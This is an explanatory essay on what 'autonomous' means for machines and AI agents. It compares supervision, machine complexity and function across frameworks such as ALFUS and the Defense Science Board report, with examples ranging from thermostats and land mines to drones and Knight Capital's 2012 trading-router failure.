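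Williams doesn't present varying outputs as sufficient for autonomy, so a defender could fairly exclude the random-number generator because it doesn't make decisions. But then the check adds nothing, because the lack of decision making already excludes the generator. This defence also doesn't help with the planner, which makes the kind of choice Williams has in mind and still gives repeatable results.

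Language models raise the same difficulty. A developer can usually set a model to pick the most probable next word at every step, which makes its answers nearly repeatable, or to pick at random among the likely ones. If repeatability determined whether a system was automatic or autonomous, changing this setting could turn an agent built on the model from automatic to autonomous without giving it any new ability to direct itself.

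It is also unclear what counts as an input. Williams attributes the variation partly to random changes the system detects in its environment, but anything a system detects is an input, so the inputs were not the same. Learning creates a similar problem. After a month in a house, a learning thermostat may choose a different temperature for a Monday morning than it did in its first week, even with the same sensor readings, because its memory has changed. If "conditions" include the memory, the thermostat may well behave as repeatably as the route planner.

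Williams's claim works better as a statement about what an observer can predict. Someone who knows the thermostat's purpose, its code and the temperature of the room still cannot predict what it will do without also knowing what it has learned. This version preserves the link with testing, since testers are in the observer's position. It also makes autonomy a matter of degree, which depends partly on how much the observer knows.

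In a footnote, Williams considers the objection that a probabilistic process could be just a very complicated automatic one if engineers know how probable each output is. He accepts that this may be true of some methods, such as Monte Carlo algorithms, which use random sampling to find an answer. But he doubts that designers could build useful systems from such methods alone. He argues that a truly self-governing system must use "evolutionary and adaptive" algorithms that let it learn and change its behaviour.

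The answer deals with the random-number generator, whose probabilities are known, but it replaces randomness with learning as the mark of autonomy. That would exclude the NATO group's level 3, which is for autonomous systems that do not learn, and the self-driving car with fixed software. The 2019 essay notes that even the broadest definitions of autonomy do not seem to require a system to keep learning throughout its life. The doubt about usefulness is also hard to sustain, because route planners are useful, as are image-recognition systems that developers freeze after training.

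Williams is more flexible elsewhere in the chapter. Under his final definition, which applies to functions instead of whole systems, autonomous functioning "may include" learning, along with reasoning, adapting to unexpected situations and self-direction. Earlier definitions had required all of these, but experts at the project's workshops preferred the looser version. Even so, Williams thinks most defence systems now labelled autonomous would be better described as automatic.

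### Range and capability in AI agents

Researchers who evaluate AI agents measure whether the same conditions produce the same results, but they treat variation as a fault. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, describes an agent that handles returned goods for a shop. On some attempts it confirms that the item has arrived, restocks it and refunds the customer, but on others it only pays the refund. One measure of consistency compares how often the agent takes each kind of action across repeated attempts, and another compares the order in which it takes them. The order matters because an interruption after the refund leaves different problems from an interruption before it.

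A shop would want this agent to score as high as possible for consistency, but by Williams's criterion, every improvement in consistency would make it less autonomous. Lassiter and Bent avoid that result by treating consistency and autonomy as separate properties.

They define autonomy as the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance, which sounds like the supervision sense. But one of the three grading schemes they report depends mainly on how many tasks the agent can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted this scheme from the levels that carmakers use. An agent with "restricted" autonomy can perform a single automated task, one with "partial" autonomy can perform a range of tasks, and one with "intermediate" autonomy can perform most tasks independently but still needs a person for critical decisions. "High" autonomy covers all tasks in certain circumstances, and "full"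 autonomy covers all tasks without oversight or control.

This solves the problem of the washing machine, which got the top score on scales of human involvement. Because it performs only one task, its autonomy is restricted even when nobody is home. But the solution depends on what "all tasks" means. The washing machine ranks near the bottom if the phrase covers everything its owner might want done, but at the top if it covers only what the machine exists to do, since it does all of that alone. The level descriptions also include the human's role at each stage, so an agent that could do everything but had to ask permission would not fit neatly into any level.

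Morris and colleagues (2023), whose main subject was how to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, link autonomy to capability more directly. As Lassiter and Bent report, they grade an AI system's performance against people. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one matches the top tenth, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. A separate scale describes the system's role:

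1. As a tool, it automates minor parts of a task that a human fully controls.
2. As a consultant, it does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it.
3. As a collaborator, it shares goals and tasks with a human on equal terms.
4. As an expert, it drives the work, while a human gives guidance or does smaller parts.
5. As an agent, it is fully autonomous.

Morris and colleagues suggest that higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI capabilities improve. They also give examples of the risks at each level, such as users losing their writing skills when AI is a tool and mass displacement of workers when it is an expert.

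Linking autonomy to capability is reasonable, since capability limits the roles a system can fill well, but capability doesn't show which role the system has in practice. Feng and colleagues object to the link for this reason and treat autonomy as a separate design decision. According to Lassiter and Bent, most evaluations of agents' autonomy nevertheless rely on capability benchmarks. A high score is evidence of what an agent could do if left alone, but whether it will be left alone depends on how its developer and users have set it up.

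## Stating supervision, complexity and function separately

A buyer has to ask separately how a machine makes its decisions and whether anyone supervises it or can stop it. Scharre and Horowitz argue that one scale cannot cover both. They observe that writers keep proposing "levels of autonomy" but that the levels rarely match. For example, the aircraft that flies alone over the Arctic for a month is near the top of Sheridan's scale but probably no higher than level 4 on Clough's.

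They replace the single scale with three dimensions:

- the command-and-control relationship, meaning whether the human is in, on or out of the loop
- the complexity of the machine, from a mechanical switch to a system that learns
- the type of decision that people hand over to the machine, such as when to brake or what to shoot at.

### Changing one dimension at a time

Scharre and Horowitz call these dimensions independent, meaning that a machine's position on one doesn't fix its position on the others. For example, letting a coding agent run without asking permission changes only its level of supervision. Similarly, only a drone's complexity changes when engineers give it better image-recognition software but its operator still approves every target. Scharre and Horowitz add that more sophisticated reasoning about a task does not necessarily give the machine control over more tasks.

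In their comparison, a mine and a toaster differ only in function. Both have the same mechanism and level of supervision, so the mine is much more dangerous only because its switch controls an explosive charge instead of a heating element. A rule would treat the two alike whether it covered every simple, unsupervised device or only sophisticated machines.

Supervision still affects risk. If a soldier had to look at whoever was on the path and then press a button, the mine would be less likely to kill a farmer, although its function would be the same. Supervising a toaster in the same way would hardly make a kitchen safer. The function determines how much harm is possible, while the supervision level and the mechanism affect how likely that harm is. Anyone assessing risk therefore has to know the function before the other two dimensions are of much use.

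Function also differs from the other two dimensions in having no single order. Scharre and Horowitz describe all three as spectrums, and supervision levels and machines can be ranked, at least roughly. Activities such as steering, landing and choosing a target could be ranked by difficulty or by danger, but the two rankings would disagree. Folding a shirt is hard for a robot and harmless, whereas setting off a charge is easy and can be lethal. Naming the function is therefore more informative than giving it a number.

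Scharre and Horowitz argue that calling a machine "autonomous" is meaningless without naming the task. One of their examples is a military aircraft with a pilot aboard and an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground. If the pilot becomes disoriented and is about to fly into a hillside, the system overrides the pilot for a few seconds. The pilot controls the aircraft for the rest of the flight, so neither "piloted" nor "autonomous" accurately describes the whole flight. Scharre and Horowitz recommend asking which tasks a person does and which a machine does.

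### Three axes with scores

A group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already tried to measure a similar set of dimensions. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes the result of seventeen workshops, starting with one attended by people from more than twenty government organisations. The group wanted common terms and measurements so that a buyer could specify how much autonomy a robot needed and a tester could check whether the robot had it.

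The group started with "levels of autonomy" but later renamed its central concept "contextual autonomous capability" in response to the objection that a washing machine needs no human interaction during a cycle, yet people don't consider it highly autonomous. Participants also asked whether an ant and an unmanned vehicle would have the same level if both were fully autonomous. Huang and colleagues reply that they might get the same number, but in completely different contexts.

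They therefore kept the human's role as one axis and added two others to describe the context. Each axis has its own metrics, including these:

- Human independence: how much of the mission time the operator spends interacting with the machine, how much of the plan people prepared beforehand, and how heavy the operator's workload is. It also matters whether the operator assigns a whole mission or controls individual motors.
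- Mission complexity: how many subtasks the mission breaks down into, how many decisions it involves and how they are linked, what knowledge it requires, and how much collaboration it needs.
- Environmental complexity: how many of the available choices are correct, how fast the surroundings change, and how easy it is to recognise what is in them. Terrain, weather, obstacles and radio interference all matter here.

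A reference table describes some of the scores from 0 to 10. On the independence axis, pure remote control scores 0. A machine scores 4 if a human approves its decisions and spends 36% to 65% of the time interacting with it. At 7, the human provides only strategic goals and interacts 6% to 35% of the time. At 10, there is almost no human interaction.

These descriptions combine how much authority the human has with how much time the human spends interacting, and the two can conflict. Suppose a machine asks for approval ten times an hour and the operator takes two seconds to answer each request. The operator is interacting for about 0.6% of the time, which suggests a score near 10. But the machine can do nothing important without approval, which suggests a 4. An accident investigator would care much more about the operator's authority than about the time spent interacting.

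### Measuring a difficult environment

The environmental axis includes a metric called the solution ratio, which is the number of choices available to the robot divided by the number that meet the task's objectives.

Suppose a robot can move in eight directions. In the middle of a large, flat field, every direction is acceptable, so the ratio of possible to acceptable directions is 8/8, or 1. In a ruined street where only two directions are useful, it is 8/2, or 4. If no direction is acceptable, the denominator is zero, and Huang and colleagues call the environment infinitely complex. If the robot is incapacitated and has no choices, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

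The ratio measures how easily a robot could choose wrongly, but not how hard it is to carry out the right choice. A railway line and a tunnel through rubble can both have a ratio of 1, because the only way is forward in each. The framework therefore adds a grade of difficulty, from open space to a gap that the machine cannot physically pass. For example, a bridge might count as "highly restrictive" if it were only 5% wider than the vehicle. The same bridge gets different grades for small and large robots, so the score no longer describes only the environment.

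It is also unclear how to score a whole route. Huang and colleagues said the total should be "cumulative" but had not yet defined the scale. If a robot passes ten junctions, each with two exits and one correct choice, adding the ratios gives 20. Multiplying them gives 1,024, which is the number of possible routes for each correct one. Two teams could therefore measure every junction identically and still report very different scores for the same route.

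### From many metrics to one number

ALFUS combines the metrics by weighted averaging. Analysts break a mission into subtasks, score each subtask on each metric, and average the scores up to the level of the whole mission. In one illustration, a reconnaissance vehicle has to move to a position at a safe distance from its target. This subtask scores 6 on one measure of mission complexity and 8 on another, with weights of 1 and 1.2, and the formula is:

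(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

The formula divides by the number of metrics. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. The choice matters because, with the illustration's weights, the formula would turn two scores of 10 into an 11. Huang and colleagues list whether weights should add up to a fixed total among their unsolved problems. For now, their guidelines allow only weights of one and, for irrelevant metrics, zero.

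Averaging can also hide a weakness that limits the robot's other abilities. If a robot scores 2 for perception and 8 for tactical behaviour, the average is 5, but a robot that can barely see cannot carry out complex tactics. Huang and colleagues recommend using the lower score in such cases.

The same difficulties arise when someone averages the three axes into a single index. The table compares a washing machine with a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot, using illustrative scores. The washing machine gets 10 for independence because it finishes its cycle without help, and 1 for each of the other axes because it does a simple job in a closed drum. The robot has a much harder job and has to cross debris in poor light. It gets 1 for independence instead of 0 on the assumption that it can drive itself between points its operator marks.

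| Machine | Independence | Mission | Environment | Index with equal weights | Index with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Bomb-disposal robot | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

With equal weights, the robot ranks higher. If independence has a weight of 0.6 and the other two axes 0.2 each, the washing machine ranks higher. When the other two axes share the remaining weight equally, the ranking switches at a weight of 0.4 for independence, where both machines score 4.6. The switch comes only from the choice of weights, since the machines and what is known about them stay the same.

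Both sets of weights are defensible. An insurer who wants to know whether a person was in charge could reasonably give most of the weight to independence, while a rescue service might care more about difficult terrain. But a reader who sees only the index scores, 6.4 and 3.4, cannot tell which purpose the weights serve.

Huang and colleagues themselves warn against relying on a single number. They allow that an index is possible, but think it is "probably an over-simplified index", and they grey it out in a diagram of the framework. They also consider three profiles, 5/5/5, 8/2/5 and 6/7/2, which give scores for independence, mission and environment in that order and all add up to 15. The 8/2/5 machine does a simple job with little help, while the 6/7/2 machine does a complicated job in easy surroundings. The group had not established whether the total of 15 was useful.

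Separate scores also help in choosing a machine for a mission. Huang and colleagues suggest that the risk of a mission grows with the gap, on any axis, between what it requires and what the machine can do. If a search of a collapsed building requires an environmental score of 8, a robot that can cope only with a 5 is a bad choice, even if it scores 9 for independence. Its independence won't help it climb over the rubble, but averaging the scores would let the high independence score offset the low environmental one.

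### Where ALFUS counts capability twice

Keeping the scores separate works only if each axis measures something different. Huang and colleagues concede that their axes "might not be totally independent", and the overlap is clearest on the axis for human independence. Most of its metrics concern the operator's time, authority and workload, but they explain what makes a system independent of humans by listing the machine's own abilities, such as sensing more of its surroundings, understanding more of what it senses, and producing complex plans.

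Suppose engineers give the bomb-disposal robot a better camera and software that drafts its route. The robot now senses more and does more of the planning, so it is more independent by the list of abilities. But the operator still watches throughout and approves every movement, so it is no more independent on a measure of human involvement.

The route-planning software also affects the robot's score on the mission axis. One metric on that axis is the percentage of the mission that the machine can perform without a plan made beforehand. This is nearly the reverse of a metric on the independence axis, the portion of the plan that people prepared in advance. If the robot's share of the planning rises from 20% to 60%, its score can rise on both axes, and averaging them would count the same improvement twice.

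The washing machine's 10 is open to question for the same reason. In the reference table, the top independence score requires that a machine need almost no human interaction and be able to negotiate with "appropriate individuals". A washing machine can't negotiate, so a strict scorer could give it a lower mark for independence even though nobody supervises it. The group added the other two axes so that a simple machine could score high for independence without appearing impressive overall, but the negotiation condition makes the independence score partly depend on sophistication again.

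This is partly because ALFUS has no axis for the complexity of the machine, which is one of Scharre and Horowitz's dimensions. Instead, it has separate axes for the complexity of the mission and of the environment. A faster processor or a better camera therefore has no obvious place in the framework, and its effects appear in the scores on other axes. Huang and colleagues noticed this gap and considered a "hidden" fourth axis for the performer of the mission, but they didn't develop it.

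Workshop participants also disagreed about whether mission complexity depends on the human's role. Some thought it did, because people and machines might break the same mission into different tasks. Others thought a mission's requirements should be the same whoever carries it out. Task complexity can be a property of the job only if the second view is right. If replacing a pilot with a computer changed the mission's complexity, the two could no longer be compared on the same job.

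These overlaps are a fault in the ALFUS definitions and don't refute Scharre and Horowitz. An evaluator could remove much of the double counting by measuring independence only by the operator's role and moving sensing and planning to an axis for the machine. The dimensions would then have distinct meanings, though they might still be related in practice. A robot that sees badly probably needs more help, just as heavy objects are often large, but weight and size are still different measurements.

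### Labelling functions instead of whole machines

A more radical proposal is to stop giving whole machines a level of autonomy. The US Defense Science Board, a committee that independently advises the Secretary of Defense, made this proposal in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The report judged levels unhelpful for design and recommended that the Pentagon abandon them, along with the debate about how to define them. The Board's task force found that different parts of the armed forces, and even groups within a single service, were spending a lot of time and money on competing definitions.

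Some of the damage came from a misreading of Sheridan's scale. According to the Defense Science Board, Sheridan's levels were terms for describing how a human and a machine were interacting at a given moment. Planners had turned them into a development roadmap, in which each level was a harder goal than the one before and a vehicle operated at one level throughout its mission. This drew attention away from the operator.

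For example, suppose a roadmap requires the next drone to replan its own route. The engineers succeed, but the operator has no way to see why the route has changed. The drone has reached a higher level, but the air force now needs a second person to work out what it is doing. The Board reported that designs based on roadmaps were brittle, meaning that they performed badly in situations nobody had planned for, and that they required extra staff.

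The task force's replacement has no levels or total score. It asks designers to examine a system in three ways:

- by the people involved, from the operator of one vehicle, through the leader who coordinates several, to the commander of the mission. The designers decide which of each person's mental tasks to give to a computer.
- by the phase of the mission, because the best division of work during a routine flight may be different from the best one during take-off or after a sudden change of target.
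- by the trade-offs in the design. For instance, software that finds the best plan for expected conditions may fail badly in unexpected ones.

A drone may hold its own course while an operator interprets the video. Under a scale of levels, someone would have to decide whether the whole drone was at level 3 or level 6. Under the Board's framework, the designers record that the computer flies and the human interprets, then ask whether this division of work should change if the radio link fails. They also have to consider the section leader, who may be coordinating four such drones and need a computer's help with a different task.

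The Defense Science Board also maintains that there are no fully autonomous systems, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers", and that human operators supervise every autonomous system at some level. This is a useful reminder that somebody chooses the mission and sets the limits, but it is less helpful for judging whether anyone can still stop a particular action. A commander who approved a minefield ten years ago supervised it in a sense, but cannot save the person who steps on a mine today. The Board's function-by-function record is more useful than its general claim for judging whether someone can still intervene.

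The proposal had some influence on how American defence researchers presented their work. Bornstein, who led the Pentagon's autonomy research community, included the Board's framework in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015), a talk to a defence-industry conference. However, the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still uses the word "levels", but applies it to particular tasks and situations, so one system can have several levels at once.

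Its example is a driverless ground vehicle. On clear roads, the vehicle navigates without oversight. If it detects a construction crew ahead, it pulls over and signals a control room, and a remote operator guides it past the roadworks before it continues alone. Its complexity stays the same throughout. The Department of Defense advises testers to examine the handovers as well as each mode, including what happens when the vehicle expects a human to intervene and nobody does. Testers would have no reason to look for that failure if the whole vehicle were assigned a single level.

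### Williams's alternative phrase

In his chapter of Williams and Scharre, Williams proposes that writers replace "autonomous system" with "system with autonomous functions". His first reason is that "system" has no natural boundary. An aircraft's flight-control computer is a system, as is the aircraft, the aircraft with its crew, and a whole country's air defences. The flight-control computer may work without human help while the larger systems that contain it include many people. Two speakers can therefore disagree about whether "the system" is autonomous only because they have drawn the boundary in different places.

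His second reason is that the label singles out one feature of a machine. It may have made sense to call a vehicle "radio-enabled" when radios were new, but the description would be pointless now that almost every military vehicle has one. Williams expects the same to happen to "autonomous" as more machines do some things by themselves.

He also thinks that a machine is autonomous only in relation to something outside it, such as a task, an environment or a person who might intervene. Autonomy is therefore not a property of the machine alone, as colour, mass and temperature are, so he prefers to say which functions are autonomous. One of his model sentences describes a reconnaissance system whose designers have "autonomised" the flight, the selection of targets and the processing of data. A reader learns from this which parts run without human control, and can infer that other parts may not.

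The phrase is a clear improvement because it specifies which part of the machine "autonomous" applies to, but it leaves unclear whether the word means that nobody supervises that part or that the part directs itself. Williams combines both meanings in his definition of autonomous functioning, which requires the machine to complete a task without human intervention and to show at least one of the sophisticated behaviours on his list, such as learning. A lift that takes passengers to the right floor by fixed rules would meet the first condition but not the second.

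Writers can avoid this ambiguity by stating the supervision level and the decision process for each function that matters. A description of a drone might read: "It plans its own route by fixed rules, and the operator can recall it at any time. It marks possible targets with a trained image-recognition model, and the operator decides whether to fire." This is longer than a single adjective, but the reader learns what the drone does, how it does it, and where a person can intervene, without having to know which theory of autonomy the writer prefers.

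### Do law and the public need a short label?

Many people will find two sentences too long. Legislators need a term they can define once and use throughout a statute, courts have to decide whether a rule applies, and newspaper headlines have room for only a few words. A full set of scores would be even less practical, because whole numbers from 0 to 10 on three axes give 11³, or 1,331, possible profiles, and no legislature will name each one. Williams accepts that policymakers can easily understand simple scales and write them into laws and regulations. He would ideally remove "autonomous system" from the language, but he considers this impractical and asks only that people explain the term when they use it.

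A law can meet the need for a short term without using a single scale, as long as the definition behind the term names a function and a supervision level. For example, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an "autonomous weapon system" as a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage ...". This definition specifies the weapon's function and the operator's role without requiring anyone to judge how intelligent the weapon is or calculate a score.

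The Department of Defense reports that this approach has remained useful. The department issued the directive in 2012 and reviewed it in 2023, after a decade of rapid progress in AI, but needed to make only minor changes, such as adding references to new offices and ethical principles. The guidebook attributes this to the use of actions as thresholds, since technical measurements would have gone out of date. This is the department's judgement of its own policy, and a definition can last without being right. Still, the department's experience is good evidence that a legal label doesn't have to depend on how sophisticated current machines are.

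A numerical threshold would also encourage manufacturers to manipulate scores. The guidebook cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a law required a licence for any machine with an autonomy index above 4.5, the bomb-disposal robot would need one, because it scores 5.0 with equal weights. Its manufacturer could argue that independence deserves a weight of 0.6, which would reduce the score to 3.4 and remove the requirement without any change to the robot. The manufacturer would find it much harder to dispute whether the robot waits for its operator before it detonates a charge.

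Labels for the public can be equally short. "Steers itself, driver must watch" covers a function and a supervision level in five words. It is more useful to drivers than "level 2" or "semi-autonomous" because they can learn from it what they still have to do. Such labels can usually omit machine complexity, since a driver can watch the road without knowing how the software recognises a lane. Safety testers do need that information, and can find it in the technical documents.

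Naming functions still requires judgement, because a military system may have too many to list. Scharre and Horowitz therefore ask which functions are critical, and a regulator would have to answer that for a weapon or a car before deciding what the label must include. A manufacturer might advertise that a drone lands itself and say nothing about who selects its targets. Such an omission can mislead the public just as badly as choosing convenient weights for a score, but it is easier to notice, because a reader can ask about the targets but may not know to question a score of 6.4.

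## Whether a simple machine that runs unsupervised is autonomous

Suppose a family goes away in winter and leaves the heating on. An old mechanical thermostat switches the boiler on and off according to a single rule, and nobody can adjust it until the family comes home. People who know exactly how the thermostat works still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

A simple machine that runs unsupervised is autonomous if autonomy means freedom from supervision. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that a household thermostat runs "fully autonomously" while its owner is away, and that the owner finds out only on returning whether it did what they wanted. The owner of an internet-connected thermostat can watch it and change the setting from a smartphone, which Scharre counts as supervision only while the owner is watching. The same device could therefore switch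 between "supervised" and "fully autonomous" several times a day as the owner opens and closes an app. This fits Williams's point that autonomy is not a property of the machine alone.

If autonomy means sophistication, the thermostat isn't autonomous. A demanding definition in the 2019 essay *Artificial Intelligence* requires a system to put together different courses of action and choose among them, using its knowledge of the world and of itself. The thermostat has two actions, on and off, and the temperature determines which one it performs. It can't adjust for an empty house.

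Some people who look only at the machine still reach the opposite answer. To separate software agents from ordinary programs, Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, and that senses and acts on that environment over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. A thermostat qualifies because it senses the air in a room and turns on the heating, which warms the air it will sense next. Its agenda can be one that its designers gave it. A payroll program does not qualify, because it runs once and stops, and the payments it calculates don't normally affect its later inputs. Franklin and Graesser accept that the thermostat is an extreme case and that their definition is too broad to be useful without further requirements, such as learning.

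On the third view, the question has to be split up. The thermostat controls the temperature of a house, uses a very simple mechanism and has no human in or on the loop while the family is away. Nobody denies these facts, so studying the thermostat further would not settle the dispute. The choice of word matters because other people will draw inferences from it.

### The same word for watched and unwatched machines

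The table sorts the example machines by supervision and by machine complexity, with the words that people would usually use for them.

| | Somebody approves its actions, or watches and can stop it | Nobody is in a position to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple machine** | A mechanical thermostat with its owner beside it. Usual word: "automatic". | A mechanical thermostat or a washing machine in an empty house; a buried land mine. Usual word: "automatic". |
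| **Sophisticated machine** | A remotely piloted drone; a driver-assistance system with an attentive driver; a coding agent that asks before each action. Usual words: "remotely piloted", "assisted", sometimes "autonomous". | A coding agent that works while its user sleeps; a learning thermostat in an empty house. Usual words: "autonomous", "smart". |

A mechanical thermostat becomes unsupervised when the family leaves, but people still call it automatic. A change in supervision is more likely to change what people call a sophisticated machine. Few people would still describe a drone as remotely piloted if it had no pilot. The usual name for an unsupervised simple machine therefore depends only on its simplicity.

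Scharre also writes that some people call a system "automatic" or "automated" because what it does is quite simple, even though it may be "fully autonomous" in the sense that it runs without supervision. He bases this on long experience of the debate, not on a count of how people use the words. There are exceptions, such as the Red Cross explainer that classes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The table also simplifies, since a modern washing machine that senses its load is much more complex than a mechanical thermostat.

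### How a correct label misleads

Suppose a hotel's insurer requires a night watch on any autonomous equipment, and the manager asks the engineer whether the hotel has any. The hotel has a pump that fills a water tank on the roof and stops when a float reaches the top. The engineer uses "autonomous" to mean that a machine learns or plans, so she truthfully answers that the pump is only automatic. The manager uses the word to mean that nobody controls the machine, so he concludes that someone controls the pump and doesn't post a night watch. If the float sticks during the night, the pump will run until morning.

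The engineer described the mechanism, and the manager took her description as an answer about supervision. He might have reasoned that a float and a switch are too simple to do much harm. That would have been a mistake too, because the harm depends on what the switch controls, as the comparison of the mine with the toaster shows.

The manager misunderstood because the engineer contrasted "automatic" with "autonomous". To someone who takes "autonomous" to mean "without human control", saying that the pump isn't autonomous sounds like saying that it is under human control. The word "automatic" doesn't cause this misunderstanding by itself. The dictionary that Williams consulted for his chapter of Williams and Scharre gives "operating by itself without human control" as the word's first meaning. If the engineer had said only that there was an automatic pump on the roof, the manager might well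 have asked who checked it. Phrases such as "only automatic" and "automatic, not autonomous" are therefore riskier than "automatic" alone.

Scharre gives good testimony that people misunderstand each other in this way. In the interview *What degree of human involvement should there be* (Sauer and Scharre, 2021), he recalls people at the United Nations arguing heatedly about autonomous systems while talking about different things. His account shows that the confusion exists among experts, but not how often a listener who hears "automatic" assumes that someone is watching.

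### Familiarity and diplomacy

Scharre suggests in the interview that people also stop calling machines autonomous once they understand them. He has noticed that people tend to use the word for things that don't exist yet or seem mysterious. Once engineers have built the machine and everyone can see how it works, the same people say it is just automated and only following its program.

The evidence for this is weak. It is one expert's recollection, without dates or named machines, and his examples don't fit the claim well. In 2016 he listed self-driving vehicles among the systems that people tend to call "automated". In 2021, when such cars were more familiar, he used an autonomous car as his example of what people call "autonomous". He had also changed his description of the category, from systems that learn to systems that pursue goals, so comparing the two examples isn't a reliable test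 of the claim.

A similar habit may affect the word "intelligence". *Artificial Intelligence* criticises scholars and practitioners for changing the standard for what counts as intelligent. Tax software that applies hand-written rules belongs to what the philosopher John Haugeland called "good old-fashioned AI", but some people would now reserve "AI" for systems that learn. This makes Scharre's suggestion more plausible but does not confirm it. Simplicity explains the thermostat's label just as well as familiarity does. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to find a machine whose label changed while its mechanism and supervision stayed the same.

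Some speakers may also benefit from using a milder word. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy, says that governments hedge about autonomous weapons, partly because the term is diplomatically loaded. He adds that the same governments boast about their work on AI. His account supports the claim that officials avoid the word "autonomous", but it doesn't show that they call the same weapons "automatic" instead or that they intend to mislead anyone. Some may avoid the word because their weapons still need a human to approve each target.

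A company looking for customers has a reason to choose the more impressive word, even if a diplomat describing the same product would avoid it. Scharre talked to American and British weapons developers and found that systems often did less by themselves than the companies' websites suggested.

### The reverse error

People also call machines autonomous when a human controls them closely. Military drones are the usual example. In 2015, Scharre pointed out in his chapter of Williams and Scharre that hobby drones costing less than $1,000 had more autonomy than the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed US Air Force drone. The hobby drones could take off, land, fly a planned route and follow a moving object without help, whereas a crew on the ground flew the Reaper.

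Someone who believes that a Reaper is autonomous may suppose that software chose the target of a strike, and fail to ask about the pilot who fired and the commander who gave the order. People make the opposite mistake when they assume that a simple unsupervised machine has a supervisor, and then look for someone who isn't there.

With the coding agent, too, people can make this error without anyone saying anything false. A software company might tell a client that its coding agent is autonomous, meaning that it works out for itself how to fix a fault. The client might then worry that nobody reviews the changes, even though an employee approves every one. Another client might be impressed, buy the same agent and let it run unattended, although it worked well for the software company only because an employee kept catching its mistakes.

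### What "automatic" gets right

Calling the thermostat or the roof pump "automatic" is correct in the complexity sense, and useful. *Artificial Intelligence* describes automation as the ability to carry out a task "without deviation", so someone who knows that the pump is automatic in this sense won't expect it to respond to a leak or a stuck float. If the engineer had called it autonomous, the manager might have sent someone to watch it, but he might also have expected it to cope with problems by itself. Relabelling every unsupervised machine as autonomous would therefore correct one false inference but introduce another.

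Scharre's account of control helps explain why the warning is valuable. When nobody supervises a machine in real time, people can still control it in two ways. They can predict what it will do, including when it will fail, and use it only where it will work. They can also correct it after something goes wrong. A simple mechanism makes prediction easier. Scharre's *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* treats mines differently from other weapons that act without a human, partly because mines are extremely simple and therefore predictable, and the people who lay them know where they are, though not who will set them off.

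Williams considers the distinction between automatic and autonomous necessary for understanding what autonomy is. He calls it "almost irrelevant" only to the appropriate amount of human control, so this remark counts less against the warning than it seems to.

Even with that limit, the remark goes too far. Knowing whether a machine is automatic or autonomous in the complexity sense helps people decide how much supervision it needs. The hotel's engineer can list most of the ways a float switch might fail, fit an overflow pipe and reasonably let the pump run alone. She couldn't make such a list for a system that learned its own rules, so she would have more reason to keep a person nearby. The classification doesn't show how much supervision a machine actually has, and Williams is right that the manager could not learn from the engineer's answer whether anyone was on the roof.

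### Too simple or too sophisticated

Scharre tells Sauer that a robot vacuum cleaner with a gun and the Terminator are both probably bad ideas, but for different reasons. Some problems come from systems that are not smart enough, and others from very sophisticated systems.

A machine that is too simple for its situation is brittle. An alarm clock set for 7 p.m. instead of 7 a.m., for example, will let its owner oversleep. More sophisticated machines can handle more situations, but their behavior is harder to predict. When eight F-22 fighter jets first crossed the International Date Line, all their computer systems shut down because testers had not discovered how the software would react. Scharre also cites an image-recognition network that labeled pictures as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence, although the pictures looked to people like static or wavy lines.

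The amount of code gives some idea of the difficulty. Scharre reports that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those rates it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. A mechanical thermostat has no code and therefore no software errors, but it can respond to a broken window only by keeping the heating on.

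Adding sophistication can therefore prevent one kind of failure while making the other more likely. How bad either becomes depends on what Scharre calls "damage potential", the harm a machine could do before a human corrects it. This depends on how hazardous the task is, how fast the machine works and how long someone takes to intervene. A thermostat that fails while its owners are away for a fortnight can do little harm, whereas a very fast machine with access to a lot of money can do enormous damage in less than an hour.

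### Knight Capital's missing counter

One such machine belonged to Knight Capital, an American stockbroker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

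Knight used an automated router to divide each customer's order into smaller orders and send them to the exchanges. An old function in the router followed a simple rule. It kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using this function in 2003 but left it in the software. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether the old function still worked. Without the counter, the function would keep sending orders indefinitely if it ran.

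In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the setting which had once switched on the old function. A technician didn't install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started the old function. The router received 212 customer orders and made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left holding billions of dollars' worth of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold billions more that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

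Knight's staff had some chance to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also wasn't connected to the router, so exceeding the limit didn't stop the orders. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally.

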